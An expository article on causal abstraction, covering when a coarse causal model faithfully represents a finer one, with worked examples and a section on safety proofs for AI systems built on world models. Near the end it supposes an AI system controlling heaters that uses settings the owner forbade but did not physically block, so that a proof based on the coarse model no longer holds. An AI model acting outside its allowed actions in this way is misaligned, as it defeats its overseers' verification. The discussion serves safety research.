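# Causal abstraction: when a coarse causal model faithfully represents a finer one

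## Two causal models of one system, and why a safety proof depends on the link between them

Causal abstraction is a relation between two causal models of the same system, a detailed one and a simpler one. A causal model is a mathematical description that can be used to work out how an intervention, which means changing part of the system from outside, affects the rest. The simpler model is an abstraction of the detailed one when both predict the same effects of interventions, apart from the detail that the simpler model leaves out.

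People reason with simplified causal models nearly everywhere. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a litre of gas, which holds about 10^22 molecules. To predict what heating does to it, people use temperature and pressure. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) mentions a political scientist who explains an election by the behaviour of blocs of voters rather than individual voters. In each case, a coarse model stands in for a fine model with many variables. Most papers call these high-level and low-level models, or macro and micro models. A coarse model can look right and still mislead someone who acts on it, and the theory of causal abstraction is an attempt to specify when it won't.

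### A structural causal model of a two-room store

The theory works with structural causal models, in the form that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. Such a model has endogenous variables, whose values the model determines, and exogenous variables, which stand for outside factors that the model takes as given. Every endogenous variable has its own equation, which gives its value from the values of other variables. A store with two rooms and a heater in each will do as an example:

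- X1 = U1
- X2 = U2
- Y1 = 3·X1 + X2
- Y2 = X1 + 3·X2

X1 and X2 are the settings of the two heaters, each from 0 to 10. Y1 and Y2 are the temperature rises, in degrees, in the rooms where the heaters stand. The exogenous variables U1 and U2 represent whatever sets the heaters when nobody interferes, such as a timer. In the equal store, each heater warms its own room by three degrees per unit and the room next door by one. The unequal store differs only in the equation Y2 = X1 + 2·X2, so the second heater warms its own room less, perhaps because of a draughty window.

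A context is one setting of all the exogenous variables, and it determines the values of all the other variables. If the timer sets U1 to 4 and U2 to 6, the rooms of the equal store warm by 18 and 22 degrees. This requires the equations to have exactly one solution in every context. Beckers and Halpern guarantee this by using only models without causal loops, while Rubenstein and colleagues allow loops if the solution is still unique.

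An intervention sets chosen variables to chosen values by replacing their equations. To set X1 to 10, written X1 ← 10 or do(X1 = 10), one replaces X1 = U1 with X1 = 10 and leaves the other equations alone. In the context above, X2 is still 6, Y1 goes up to 36 and Y2 to 28. An intervention on a variable can change its effects but not its causes. Someone who uses an air conditioner to hold the first room at a rise of 20 replaces the equation for Y1, and the heaters stay at 4 and 6. Using algebra to solve the original Y1 equation for X1 would give the wrong heater setting.

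The replacement should also correspond to something a person could do, at least in principle. Rubenstein and colleagues describe a room with a window and two light bulbs, where the experimenter cannot reach the switch but can remove the bulbs. Their model therefore includes interventions that make a bulb dark but none that light one.

Usually nobody knows the context, so a model also carries a probability distribution over contexts. Suppose that the timer sets both heaters to 2 on half of all days and both to 8 on the other half. Left alone, the equal store then shows rises of (8, 8) or (32, 32), with probability one half each. Under X1 ← 10 it shows (32, 16) or (38, 34), again with one half each. In general, the probability of an outcome v under an intervention is the total probability of the contexts that lead to v once the equations have changed:

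P(v under X ← x) = Pr({u : M(u, X ← x) = v})

Here M(u, X ← x) is the solution of the altered equations in context u. An ordinary statistical model with fixed parameters yields one distribution over its variables, whereas a structural causal model, as Rubenstein and colleagues stress, yields one for each intervention. The undisturbed system is the case with no intervention.

### Acting first or summarising first

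Suppose the store's owner cares only about the mean heating, (X1 + X2)/2, and the mean rise, (Y1 + Y2)/2. The coarse model has these two variables and one equation that gives the mean rise from the mean heating. This is a small example of a pattern analysed by Rubenstein and colleagues and by Beckers and Halpern, in which a linear system has many causes and many effects, and the coarse model keeps the average of the causes and the average of the effects.

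There are two ways to calculate how a change to the heaters affects the mean rise, and they may not give the same answer. The owner can act first and summarise afterwards, by setting both heaters in the fine model, calculating the two temperatures from its equations, and averaging them. Or the owner can summarise first and act in the small model, by averaging the heater settings, setting the mean heating to that number, and reading off the mean rise.

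The central question of the field is whether two routes from the same fine intervention lead to the same result. One route runs the fine model and translates the outcome into coarse terms, while the other translates the intervention and runs the coarse model. Beckers and Halpern describe the question this way, and Zennaro's 2022 review, *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models*, finds the same intuition behind all the definitions it covers. The formal version, called the agreement condition, requires the two results to match for every allowed intervention, meaning every intervention on a list the modeller chooses beforehand. When the results differ, the distance between them is a natural measure of how wrong the coarse model is, and *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023) defines its abstraction error this way.

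The unequal store is the harder case because, unlike in the equal store, the effect of a unit of heating on the building as a whole depends on which heater supplies it. The mean heating doesn't show which heater is on. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) describes the problem in general terms. If two fine interventions correspond to the same coarse intervention, but they have different effects in the fine model, the coarse model cannot match both. How much that matters to the owner depends on how they plan to use the heaters and how large an error is tolerable.

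For a long time, modellers clustered variables and hoped this would preserve the causal relations. Beckers and Halpern cite Iwasaki and Simon (1994) and Chalupka, Eberhardt and Perona (2015, 2016) as examples. In 2017, Rubenstein and colleagues gave the first general definition of when two structural causal models are consistent under interventions, which they called an exact transformation. Beckers and Halpern then showed that unrelated models can satisfy this definition, and proposed a series of stricter ones.

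The field has grown since. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) identify three main uses: answering causal questions at a different level from that of the data, explaining what a neural network computes, and getting AI systems to find causal variables in raw data. Applied work has followed. In *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), an auditor builds a coarse model of an image generator once, then uses it to answer many questions with little further computation. Lorenz and Tull say the field has no unified formalism and no consensus on which definition suits which situation. They offer their own formalism in the language of category theory, the mathematics of structure and composition, as does *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025).

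### Fitting undisturbed data is a different test

A causal model can pass the usual test of predicting new data and still be wrong about what happens when someone intervenes. Suppose a rival model of the equal store assumes that no heat passes between the rooms (Y1 = 4·X1 and Y2 = 4·X2). Because the timer always gives both heaters the same setting, the rival fits every undisturbed day perfectly. It correctly gives (8, 8) with both heaters at 2 and (32, 32) with both at 8, and ten more years of records would not show that it is wrong. But if someone turns the first heater to 10 on a day when the second is at 2, the rival predicts (40, 8), while the store reaches (32, 16).

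The problem is general, although the example is contrived. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, study Pearl's ladder of causation, whose rungs are seeing, doing and imagining. The Causal Hierarchy Theorem, a result from this line of work, concerns the step from one rung to the next. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates it as the claim that, for almost all causal models, observation leaves the effects of interventions underdetermined. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021) applies this to neural networks, showing that for almost any true model there is a neural causal model that reproduces the undisturbed data exactly but behaves differently under intervention. A modeller who also knows which variables directly affect which can sometimes recover the right answers from undisturbed data, but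 that knowledge has to come from a source other than the data.

Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, produced the effect in image classifiers. They trained networks on 60,000 pictures of three handwritten digits in which ink colour was correlated with digit size. The networks made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. But when the experimenters edited one digit at a time, the networks' answers differed from the labels implied by the digits' shapes on 26% of the edits, the same rate as for labels based on ink colour. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove a lower bound on the worst-case error under intervention for any learner that uses only observational data. The bound depends on which situations the data contain, not on the number of examples, so more pictures would not have helped.

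*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a broader comparison. It tests more than thirty ways of scoring a coarse model on ten simulated systems for which a good coarse model already exists. These include a gas of particles, described by the ideal gas law, and a population of predators and prey, described by the standard equations for their numbers. The test set also contains deliberately spoiled versions of the good models. Only scores that compare the coarse and fine models under intervention reliably separated the good from the spoiled, and only if the test also disturbed the fine variables that the coarse model ignores. Some of the spoiled versions were designed to be identical to the good ones in undisturbed data, so ordinary goodness-of-fit was bound to fail on those. But the interventional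 scores also did best on the full benchmark, which is more informative.

### What a safety proof is about

An AI system's actions are interventions on the world, some of which have no recorded precedent. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose giving such systems a quantitative safety guarantee, since testers can always miss a failure. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification or, failing that, bounds the probability that it does not. By their definition, the guarantee holds "with respect to the world model". The model needs only enough detail to express the specification, but they acknowledge that a more abstract model can make the proof easier to find and the predictions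 less accurate. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) makes a related case for AI agents that learn world models open to formal analysis, and cites work on learning such models with a measurable abstraction error.

If an AI system controls the two heaters under a specification that the mean rise must never exceed some limit, a verifier can use the coarse equation to prove that the system's settings always respect the limit. But the proof covers only the coarse equation, so even if every step is correct, in the unequal store the building can still get hotter than the theorem allows. Applying the conclusion to the building requires a further premise, that the coarse model responds to the system's interventions as the building does, or errs by no more than a known amount.

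Causal abstraction can supply part of that premise. It compares one model with another, so even if the coarse and fine models agree perfectly, measurement and experiment are still needed to establish whether the fine model is right about the building. How much remains to be established depends on the system. Lorenz and Tull observe that when the fine model is a neural network, the investigator knows it completely. A fine model of the weather or a human brain, however, is itself only an approximation to a truth that nobody has access to. A world model that has to cover people and institutions is in much the same position as a weather model.

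## Choosing the coarse variables

To build a coarse model, one must choose its variables and how the detailed state of the system determines their values. The state map, usually written τ, specifies both. It is a function that assigns a coarse state to each state of the fine model. In the two-room store, τ maps the four numbers (X1, X2, Y1, Y2) to two, the mean heating and the mean rise. The coarse model cannot recover any distinction that τ erases, however good its equations are.

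### Grouping, adding, merging and dropping

An election example from Beckers and Halpern uses most of the common operations. In the fine model, 99 voters each vote for or against a proposition, the campaign can run either of two advertisements, and another variable records the total vote in favour. The voters fall into three blocs of 33 whose members respond to the advertisements in the same way. The coarse model keeps the advertisements, groups the votes by bloc, replaces each group with its sum, and merges the possible totals into two values, one for each outcome. Someone who cared only about the advertisements and the winner could also drop the bloc sums.

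Most coarse models in this literature have a state map of one particular shape, which Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, call constructive. The modeller partitions the fine variables, which means splitting them into groups so that each variable belongs to exactly one. Groups Z1 to Zn each produce one coarse variable, and a leftover group, which may be empty, holds the variables that the modeller drops. Each coarse variable has its own function, which looks only at its own group:

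τ(v) = (τ1(z1), …, τn(zn))

Here v is a fine state and zi is the part of v that gives the values of the variables in group Zi. In the store, the heaters form one group and the rooms form the other, both functions are averages, and every fine variable belongs to one of the two groups. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023), in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, build the same kind of map in three steps: choose the relevant fine variables, assign each to a coarse variable, then specify which fine values correspond to which coarse value.

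Some sensible state maps don't divide the fine variables into separate groups, one for each coarse variable. Beckers and Halpern describe a falling object by its velocity, height and mass at the fine level, and by its kinetic and potential energy at the coarse level. Both energies depend on mass, so it can't belong to just one group. They still count this as an abstraction, provided that no intervention changes the mass alone.

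A bad partition can also make the direction of a coarse arrow depend on which actions are available. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) has a toy system with four variables in which X1 influences Y1, but Y2 influences X2. Suppose a modeller averages the two X's and the two Y's. Someone who acts on the system through X1 and Y1 will correctly conclude that the average X causes the average Y, while someone who acts through X2 and Y2 will correctly conclude the reverse. Grouping X1 with Y2 (the causes) and Y1 with X2 (the effects) would have avoided the problem, but modellers often group variables by name or kind, which here means putting the X's together and the Y's together.

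### Merging states that have the same effect

An alternative to guessing at groups is to derive them from the effects themselves. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2015), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, start with one very detailed cause, such as an image with thousands of pixels, and one very detailed effect, such as a recording from many neurons. Two images i1 and i2 belong to the same class if showing either one gives every possible recording j the same probability:

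i1 ~ i2 exactly when P(j | do(i1)) = P(j | do(i2)) for every j

Two recordings belong to the same class if they are as likely as each other whichever image the experimenter shows:

j1 ~ j2 exactly when P(j1 | do(i)) = P(j2 | do(i)) for every i

The classes of images become the values of the coarse cause, and the classes of recordings become the values of the coarse effect.

They tried the algorithm on 100 simulated neurons. Each image contained a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither. A horizontal bar made half of the neurons fire in a single pulse with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar made the same neurons fire in a 30 Hz rhythm with probability 0.8. The other neurons fired in a rhythm of their own half the time, regardless of the image. From 10,000 images and the simulated responses, the algorithm recovered the four kinds of image and the four kinds of response (pulse, rhythm,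 both, neither). Its classes did not depend on the rhythm of the unresponsive neurons, whereas grouping the recordings by similarity alone would have split every class in two because of that rhythm.

Chalupka and colleagues prove that these classes give the coarsest description that loses nothing about the effects of interventions on the cause. Still coarser variables can be legitimate if the modeller gives up some of the effects. "Is there a horizontal bar?" is a good coarse cause of the pulse, because the vertical bar makes no difference to it. "Is there a vertical bar?" is not, because the probability of a pulse is then 0 or 0.8 depending on whether a horizontal bar is also there. (Total cholesterol, which adds up two kinds of lipid with different effects on the heart, has the same defect.)

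If the mean rise is the only effect of interest, the method merges heater settings with the same total in the equal store, which is equivalent to using the mean heating. In the unequal store, the mean rise is (4·X1 + 3·X2)/2, so the method merges settings with the same value of 4·X1 + 3·X2, and the plain mean is the wrong variable. If the owner cares about each room separately, the method merges nothing in either store, because no two heater settings produce the same rises in both rooms.

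That disappointing result is more typical than the neat one. Chalupka and colleagues acknowledge that the classes may be barely coarser than the fine states, or no coarser, and they treat whether a given system has useful coarse causes as an empirical question. Probabilities in a real system are unlikely to be exactly equal, so in practice an algorithm has to merge states whose effects are only similar.

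The other practical difficulty is the number of experiments, since the definition requires an intervention for every fine state. A theorem reduces this number. If a researcher applies the same merging rule to data collected without intervention, using ordinary conditional probabilities, the resulting classes never combine states with different causal effects, except in a set of cases with measure zero. The classes may still separate states that have the same effect, so the researcher can run one experiment per class and merge the classes whose effects match.

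### El Niño from maps of wind and water

El Niño is a recurrent warming of the eastern equatorial Pacific that disturbs weather across much of the world, and La Niña is its cold counterpart. The US weather agency NOAA defines El Niño by a single number, the three-month average sea surface temperature in a rectangle of ocean called the Niño 3.4 region, which must be more than 0.5°C above normal. In *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning*, Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues (2016) asked whether an algorithm given no information about El Niño would find it in maps of wind and sea surface temperature.

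The researchers used data from 1979 to 2014 on a grid of 9 by 55 points across the equatorial Pacific, which gave 13,140 maps of east–west wind and as many of sea surface temperature, each a running weekly average. A neural network learned to predict the temperature map from the wind map, and the algorithm put wind maps with similar predictions into the same class. It then classified the temperature maps by how typical they were of each wind class. The researchers chose to have four wind classes and four temperature classes, a number they call rather arbitrary, and named the classes afterwards. The table shows the estimated probability of each temperature state given the wind state.

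| Wind state | Cold American coast | El Niño | La Niña | Warm American coast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easterly at the equator | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Westerly at the equator | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Easterly north of the equator | about 1/10 | 0 | 1/4 | about 2/3 |
| Easterly south of the equator | 3/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

The El Niño state occurs only when the wind at the equator is unusually westerly, as climate scientists would expect. In the Niño 3.4 region, about 75% of the weeks in that state were more than 0.5°C warmer than normal, and about 85% of the weeks in the La Niña state were more than 0.5°C colder than normal. These percentages measure how pure each state is, not how many of all El Niño or La Niña weeks it includes. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the share of weeks in the El Niño state that were strong episodes, more than 1.5°C warmer than normal. The share is more than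 half in one passage and about a quarter in another.

Two checks suggest that the pattern lies in the relation between wind and water temperature rather than in the look of the temperature maps. Standard clustering, which groups maps that look alike, did no better at picking out El Niño, even with 16 clusters. And when the researchers shuffled the maps in time, which broke the link between wind and temperature, all four wind classes gave practically the same probabilities and the El Niño state disappeared.

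It is less clear whether the westerly wind pattern causes El Niño. All the data are observational, and sea temperature also affects wind, while the theorem about undisturbed data covers only systems without such feedback. Chalupka and colleagues suggest forcing the westerly pattern in a detailed climate model to see whether El Niño becomes more likely. Beckers and colleagues use the study as their running example of a constructive state map, with one group of fine variables for wind and another for temperature. They stress that the coarse model only approximates what the ocean does.

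### Coarse variables that constrain each other

Coarse variables that each make sense alone may not work together as a causal model. Beckers and Halpern show this with a grid of 100 × 100 pixels, each black or white. The coarse model has two variables, the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half, each ranging from 0 to 5,000. The halves share a quarter of the grid, or 2,500 pixels, so the two counts can never differ by more than 2,500. If the upper half is entirely black, for example, the left half has at least 2,500 black pixels, however the other pixels are set.

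We cannot set one of these counts and leave the other alone, as we normally can with two variables in a causal model. To fix the upper count, we have to fix every pixel in the upper half, including those also in the left half, and after that the left count can take only 2,501 of its 5,001 values. The coarse intervention "set the upper count to 4,000" therefore has no counterpart in the fine model. Only interventions that set both counts have counterparts, and only for pairs of values that a grid could have.

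Beckers and Halpern mention a repair that uses a single count of the black pixels in the two halves taken together. This works, but it no longer distinguishes up from left. A modeller who needs both counts can instead use three variables, which count the black pixels in the upper-left, upper-right and lower-left quarters. These quarters don't overlap, so each count can be set independently, and adding the upper-left count to each of the other two gives the original counts. The same problem can arise with any statistics about overlapping groups, such as the number of patients over 65 and the number with diabetes. A partition into non-overlapping groups solves it there too, but requires more variables.

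### Harm has to be visible in the coarse state

So far the state map has had to suit the causal relations. A safety proof adds a condition of a different kind. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues require a world model with enough detail to express the safety specification, and for a state map this has a precise meaning. Whenever two fine states have the same coarse state, either both are harmful or neither is:

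if τ(v) = τ(v′), then v is harmful exactly when v′ is harmful

Suppose that neither room of the equal store may warm by more than 30 degrees. With the heaters at 10 and 2, the rooms warm by 32 and 16 degrees, so one room exceeds the limit. With both heaters at 6, each room warms by 24 degrees, and neither does. The mean rise is 24 degrees in both cases, exactly as the coarse equation for this store, mean rise = 4 × mean heating, predicts. But because the mean is the same, it can't be used to tell which case breaks the limit.

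The owner could keep the coarse model and impose a stricter limit on the mean. Let S be the total heating, X1 + X2. The mean rise is 2·S, and the warmer room rises by S plus twice the larger heater setting. The worst case puts as much of the total as possible on one heater, which goes up to 10. If the total is 10 or less, the warmer room then rises by 3·S, which is at most 30. If the total is larger, it can rise by S + 20, which is more than 30. The stricter limit is therefore a mean rise of 20, the highest that guarantees neither room rises by more than 30. If the mean rise is above 30, at least one room is too warm. If it is between 20 and 30, the coarse state doesn't determine whether either room is too warm.

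The stricter limit rules out some settings that the original specification allows, such as both heaters at 7.5, which would warm each room by exactly 30 degrees. The limit of 20 comes from the fine model, since it depends on the range of the heaters and on the heat that passes between the rooms. If someone could also cool one room so that its rise stayed at zero, the limit on the mean would fall to 15.

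A better solution is to choose different variables. The owner can take the rise in the warmer room as the coarse effect and, following Chalupka and colleagues, merge heater settings that have the same influence on it. The coarse cause is then three times the larger setting plus the smaller one. This model also has one cause and one effect, it is exact for heater settings, and it gives 32 for the dangerous setting and 24 for the harmless one. The owner could go further and reduce the effect to "breach" or "no breach", grouping the heater settings by which of the two they cause. No coarser model could predict harm in this store. But to build it, the owner would first have to work out which settings cause a breach, which is the problem the coarse model was meant to solve.

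A modeller needs to decide which harm matters before merging values, because merging by causal effect alone can group very different outcomes, as Kinney and Watson show in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (2020). In their invented example, a person who smokes Marlboro has a 2.6% chance of dying before 50 and a 2.6% chance of living past 90. For other brands both figures are 2.4%, and for non-smokers both are 0.1%. The rule for effects merges dying before 50 with living past 90 because the two outcomes are equally likely under every intervention. The rule for causes keeps Marlboro smokers separate from other smokers because of a trivial difference of 0.2 percentage points in each probability.

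Kinney and Watson propose merging causes and outcomes by utility, a number for how much an agent values each combination of the two. Two outcomes are merged only if they have the same utility whatever the cause. Causes are treated as actions the agent could choose, and two are merged if both have the highest expected utility available, or if neither does. When Kinney and Watson reanalysed the El Niño data for an imaginary agent with a strong preference for water at about 26°C, the method singled out only an extreme version of the westerly wind pattern. They anticipate the objection that such a method merely reflects the agent's interests, and reply that scientific discovery is goal-oriented anyway.

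This complaint has little force for safety work, because a specification is a statement of what somebody cares about. The rule for outcomes is suitable as long as the utilities distinguish harmful outcomes from harmless ones. But the rule for actions doesn't work, because a verifier has to tell a slightly wasteful action from a catastrophic one, and the rule puts both in the same class since neither is the best available.

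### How much detail to keep

A coarse model can agree perfectly with the fine model and carry no information. Zennaro and colleagues point out that a laboratory could replace its model of lung cancer with a model that has a single state. Every outcome maps to that state, so the order of acting and summarising makes no difference, and the error is zero. They conclude that a modeller should weigh consistency against the information lost, and they offer numerical measures of both. An exact copy of the fine model also agrees perfectly, and the hard choices lie between these two extremes. The condition about harm rules out the one-state model unless every fine state is harmful or none is, so a specification at least sets a minimum of detail.

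The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, in *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, has a rival criterion that begins with neither a specification nor a list of effects. On his account, a good summary of some chunk of the world keeps the information that is relevant far away. If X is the full detail of the chunk and f(X) is the summary, then for anything Y that is far enough from X,

P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X))

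"Far" here means that many other variables lie between X and Y. Noise in those variables wipes out most of the detail. An astronomer predicting the sun's path needs the mass, position and momentum of other stars but not the arrangement of matter inside them. Wentworth hypothesizes that most human concepts are summaries of this sort, and that a wide range of minds would arrive at roughly the same ones.

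If he is right, a modeller has some reason to expect small summaries to exist, and some idea of where to look for them, before anyone has listed the questions the model must answer. The criterion helps less in deciding whether a particular summary is good enough for a particular purpose. The total heating is all that matters for the store's electricity bill, which is far from the rooms in this sense, but an employee in the first room is close to the heater and needs more than the total. *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent* (Soto, 2024), a published conversation with Wentworth, discusses the idea that such abstractions depend on one's goals, using pressure as the example. A safety specification is often about harm to particular people in particular places, the kind of detail that averages out at a distance.

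The equation above also covers only prediction, not intervention. A fluid model that records only how much matter is in each small region of space predicts well as long as the molecules are spread out in the usual way. If someone pushed all the molecules in one region into a corner of it, the model's summary of the fluid would stay the same, but the fluid would behave differently. Whether a summary is adequate therefore depends on which interventions its users need to consider, and few engineers need to consider this one.

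## Deciding which interventions the coarse model must get right

Whether the mean heating is a good coarse variable in the unequal store depends on how people use the heaters. If a single dial gives both heaters the same setting, the mean rise is always 3.5 times the mean heating, so the coarse model is always right. If someone can set the heaters separately, a mean heating of 5 can warm the building by 20 degrees (first heater at 10, second off), by 15 degrees (first off, second at 10) or by anything in between. The store's equations are the same in both cases, but the allowed interventions differ. These are the fine interventions for which the coarse model has to be right.

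A claim that one model abstracts another is always relative to a list of allowed interventions. Rubenstein and colleagues point out that their examples of exact agreement, including averaging many causes and many effects, would fail if they allowed more interventions. Beckers and Halpern describe the list loosely as "the set of interventions that we care about for some reason or other", and give the ones we can control as an example.

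Scientists can choose which experiments their model must predict correctly. Someone who wants a safety proof has less choice, because an AI system that controls the heaters isn't limited to the actions the modeller lists. The list must cover everything the system can do, including combinations of actions and actions nobody expects. If the system can also run an air conditioner, or message an employee who will turn a heater by hand, the list must include those actions too. The model must also include what other people do independently, such as leaving a door open, usually as part of the context.

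### Total cholesterol and heart disease

Doctors once thought that total blood cholesterol was an important cause of heart disease, and researchers tested this with diets that raised or lowered it. According to Rubenstein and colleagues, some experiments found that higher total cholesterol led to more heart disease, and others found that it led to less. The total is the sum of low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL). Rubenstein and colleagues cite the American Heart Association for the consensus that LDL makes heart disease more likely and HDL makes it less likely. A diet can raise the total by raising either one.

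Some invented numbers show how the studies could conflict. Suppose that a patient's risk of heart disease, in per cent, is

risk = 10 + 0.1·(LDL − 120) − 0.2·(HDL − 50)

and that four diets each bring total cholesterol from 170 to 190.

| Diet | LDL | HDL | Total | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual diet | 120 | 50 | 170 | 10% |
| Raises LDL | 140 | 50 | 190 | 12% |
| Raises HDL | 120 | 70 | 190 | 6% |
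| Raises both equally | 130 | 60 | 190 | 9% |
| Raises LDL, lowers HDL | 160 | 30 | 190 | 18% |

"Set total cholesterol to 190" therefore has no single effect on the risk. A researcher who only used diets that raise LDL would conclude that each extra unit of total cholesterol adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk, while one who only used diets that raise HDL would conclude that each extra unit removes 0.2 points. Both would be right about every diet of the kind they used, and larger studies of the same diets would only make them more confident. Each has an exact coarse model for one list of interventions, but no coarse model with total cholesterol as its only cause is exact for both lists.

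The philosophers Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines used this case in 2004 to illustrate ambiguous manipulations, actions whose effects depend on how they are performed but whose descriptions don't specify how. Total cholesterol violates what *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* calls the abstract invariance condition. Under this condition, two fine values may share a coarse value only if they have the same effect on the coarse variables in every context. According to the paper, modellers generally assume that the condition holds but can seldom check it, and methods that compress data without regard to causes are likely to violate it.

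The obvious solution is to keep LDL and HDL as separate variables, as Rubenstein and colleagues recommend. In the unequal store, using a weighted sum of the heater settings would also solve the problem. But there may be too many of these better variables to handle, or nobody may know what they are.

### Deriving the intervention map from the state map

To check whether the coarse model gets a fine intervention right, we need an intervention map, ω, which specifies the corresponding coarse intervention. Rubenstein and colleagues let the modeller choose ω, subject to a few conditions, but Beckers and Halpern argue that this allows too much freedom. They compare two models, each with binary variables X1 and X2. In the first model X2 copies X1, and in the second the variables are unrelated. Suppose the only allowed interventions set X1 in the first model and set both variables to the same value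 in the second. A modeller can then translate "set X1 to 1" as "set both to 1", and back again. The models agree perfectly in both directions, even though X1 affects X2 only in the first.

Beckers and Halpern's remedy is to derive the intervention map from the state map. Take a fine intervention X ← x and collect every fine state in which X has the value x, including states that the equations would never produce. Then apply τ to all of them. If the result is exactly the set of coarse states in which some coarse variables Y have the values y, the intervention translates as Y ← y:

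ω(X ← x) = (Y ← y) exactly when τ({fine states with X = x}) = {coarse states with Y = y}

At most one coarse intervention can satisfy this condition. If none does, the fine intervention has no translation. In the example with two yes-or-no variables, the state map leaves every state unchanged, so "set X1 to 1" can only translate as itself, which removes the spurious agreement.

The table applies the rule to the store, assuming that each room's rise can be anything from 0 to 40 degrees.

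| Fine intervention | Coarse values still possible | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| None | mean heating 0 to 10, mean rise 0 to 40 | none needed: no coarse intervention |
| Both heaters at 6 | mean heating 6, mean rise 0 to 40 | mean heating ← 6 |
| Heaters at 10 and 2 | mean heating 6, mean rise 0 to 40 | mean heating ← 6 |
| First heater at 10 | mean heating 5 to 10, mean rise 0 to 40 | does not exist |
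| Both rooms held at 20 | mean heating 0 to 10, mean rise 20 | mean rise ← 20 |
| First room held at 20 | mean heating 0 to 10, mean rise 10 to 30 | does not exist |

Setting only the first heater to 10 has no translation in the coarse model. The second heater can still be anywhere from 0 to 10, so the mean heating can be anywhere from 5 to 10, but a coarse intervention either fixes the mean at one value or leaves its whole range open. Fixing a single vote in favour in the election example has no translation either, because the total for that voter's bloc can still be anything from 1 to 33.

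An observation by Rubenstein and colleagues supports the same conclusion without the rule. Setting a coarse variable makes it constant. If the timer runs both heaters at 2 on half of all days and at 8 on the other half, turning the first heater to 10 makes the mean heating 6 or 9, depending on the day, and the mean rise in the equal store 24 or 36. Neither variable is constant, so no setting of the coarse variables could produce this result, whatever the coarse equations are.

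The limits on the heaters' settings matter. If the settings could be any number, positive or negative, fixing the first heater at 10 would still allow any mean heating, so the rule would translate the intervention as doing nothing. The same problem arises in Beckers and Halpern's example of a falling object, whose coarse variables are kinetic and potential energy. Setting only the mass changes both energies but leaves every combination of them possible, so the rule translates it as no intervention and the agreement condition fails.

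When an agent acts step by step, adding one intervention to another, the translations must also build on each other. Suppose the timer always holds the first heater at 10. Turning the second heater off fixes the mean heating at 5, so a modeller might translate this as "set the mean heating to 5". Turning the first heater off as well brings the mean to 0. In the store, someone can do this while leaving the second heater off, but in the coarse model it means undoing the earlier intervention, since the mean can't be both 5 and 0. Rubenstein and colleagues give an example of this form and rule out such translations by requiring that whenever one fine intervention extends another, its translation extends the other's. The derived map satisfies this automatically, because extending an intervention can only shrink the set of compatible states.

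An intervention can have a translation and still be unsafe to reason about. In the unequal store, the mean rise is 23 degrees with the heaters at 10 and 2, but 21 degrees with both at 6. These settings have the same translation, so one coarse equation cannot give both numbers. The derived map therefore excludes interventions that only partly determine a coarse variable, but it still allows ambiguous ones like these.

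### Forbidding the troublesome interventions

A modeller can remove the interventions that cause trouble from the list, as Beckers and Halpern do when they rule out changing the falling object's mass alone. Another of their examples has three yes-or-no variables, which we can picture as lamps. Two rooms each have their own lamp, a third lamp lights both rooms, and the coarse model records only whether each room is lit. With the shared lamp off, each room can still be lit or dark, so the rule translates "turn the shared lamp off" as doing nothing. This translation is wrong, because turning off the shared lamp makes dark rooms more likely. Beckers and Halpern fix this by allowing only interventions that hold the shared lamp off. The list then excludes even leaving all the lamps alone, and the coarse model applies only while somebody keeps the shared lamp off.

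Removing an intervention from the allowed list does not stop an AI system from performing it. Suppose that the mean rise in the unequal store must not exceed 18 degrees, and that the owner forbids unequal settings but does not block them. A verifier that assumes equal settings can prove that a mean heating of 5 is safe, because the mean rise is then 3.5 × 5 = 17.5 degrees. But if the system has a goal that more warmth serves, such as keeping customers comfortable with as little heating as possible, it has a reason to put all the heating on the first heater even if it does not aim to defeat the proof, and the mean rise is then 20 degrees.

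Forbidding an intervention works if the restriction is physical. If the owner wires both heaters to one dial, the system cannot choose between versions of a coarse intervention, and the coarse equation is exact for everything the system can do with the dial. But the system can then no longer heat one room without the other, even when that would be harmless and useful. The owner also has to be sure that the system cannot control the heaters any other way.

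### Assuming how the coarse intervention will be carried out

People seldom worry about ambiguity in everyday interventions because they have a fair idea of how these will be carried out. Beckers and colleagues give the example of setting a room to 70°F. We don't consider the case where one corner becomes extremely hot and the rest freezes so that the average is still 70°F, perhaps because we know the heater has a fan that spreads the warmth fairly evenly. They add that excluding such rare cases is often the whole point of an abstraction, and that we often know our own actions only in coarse terms.

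They represent this knowledge with an intervention distribution, which gives the probability that someone performing a coarse intervention does so through each of the fine interventions that translate to it. Every version has a positive probability, but with a fan heater, the frozen room would be extremely unlikely. The modeller can then judge the coarse model by its average error over the versions instead of its worst error.

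Suppose that staff who want a mean heating of 5 in the unequal store set both heaters to 5 half of the time, use only the first heater a quarter of the time, and use only the second a quarter of the time. The average rise is then

0.5 × 17.5 + 0.25 × 20 + 0.25 × 15 = 17.5

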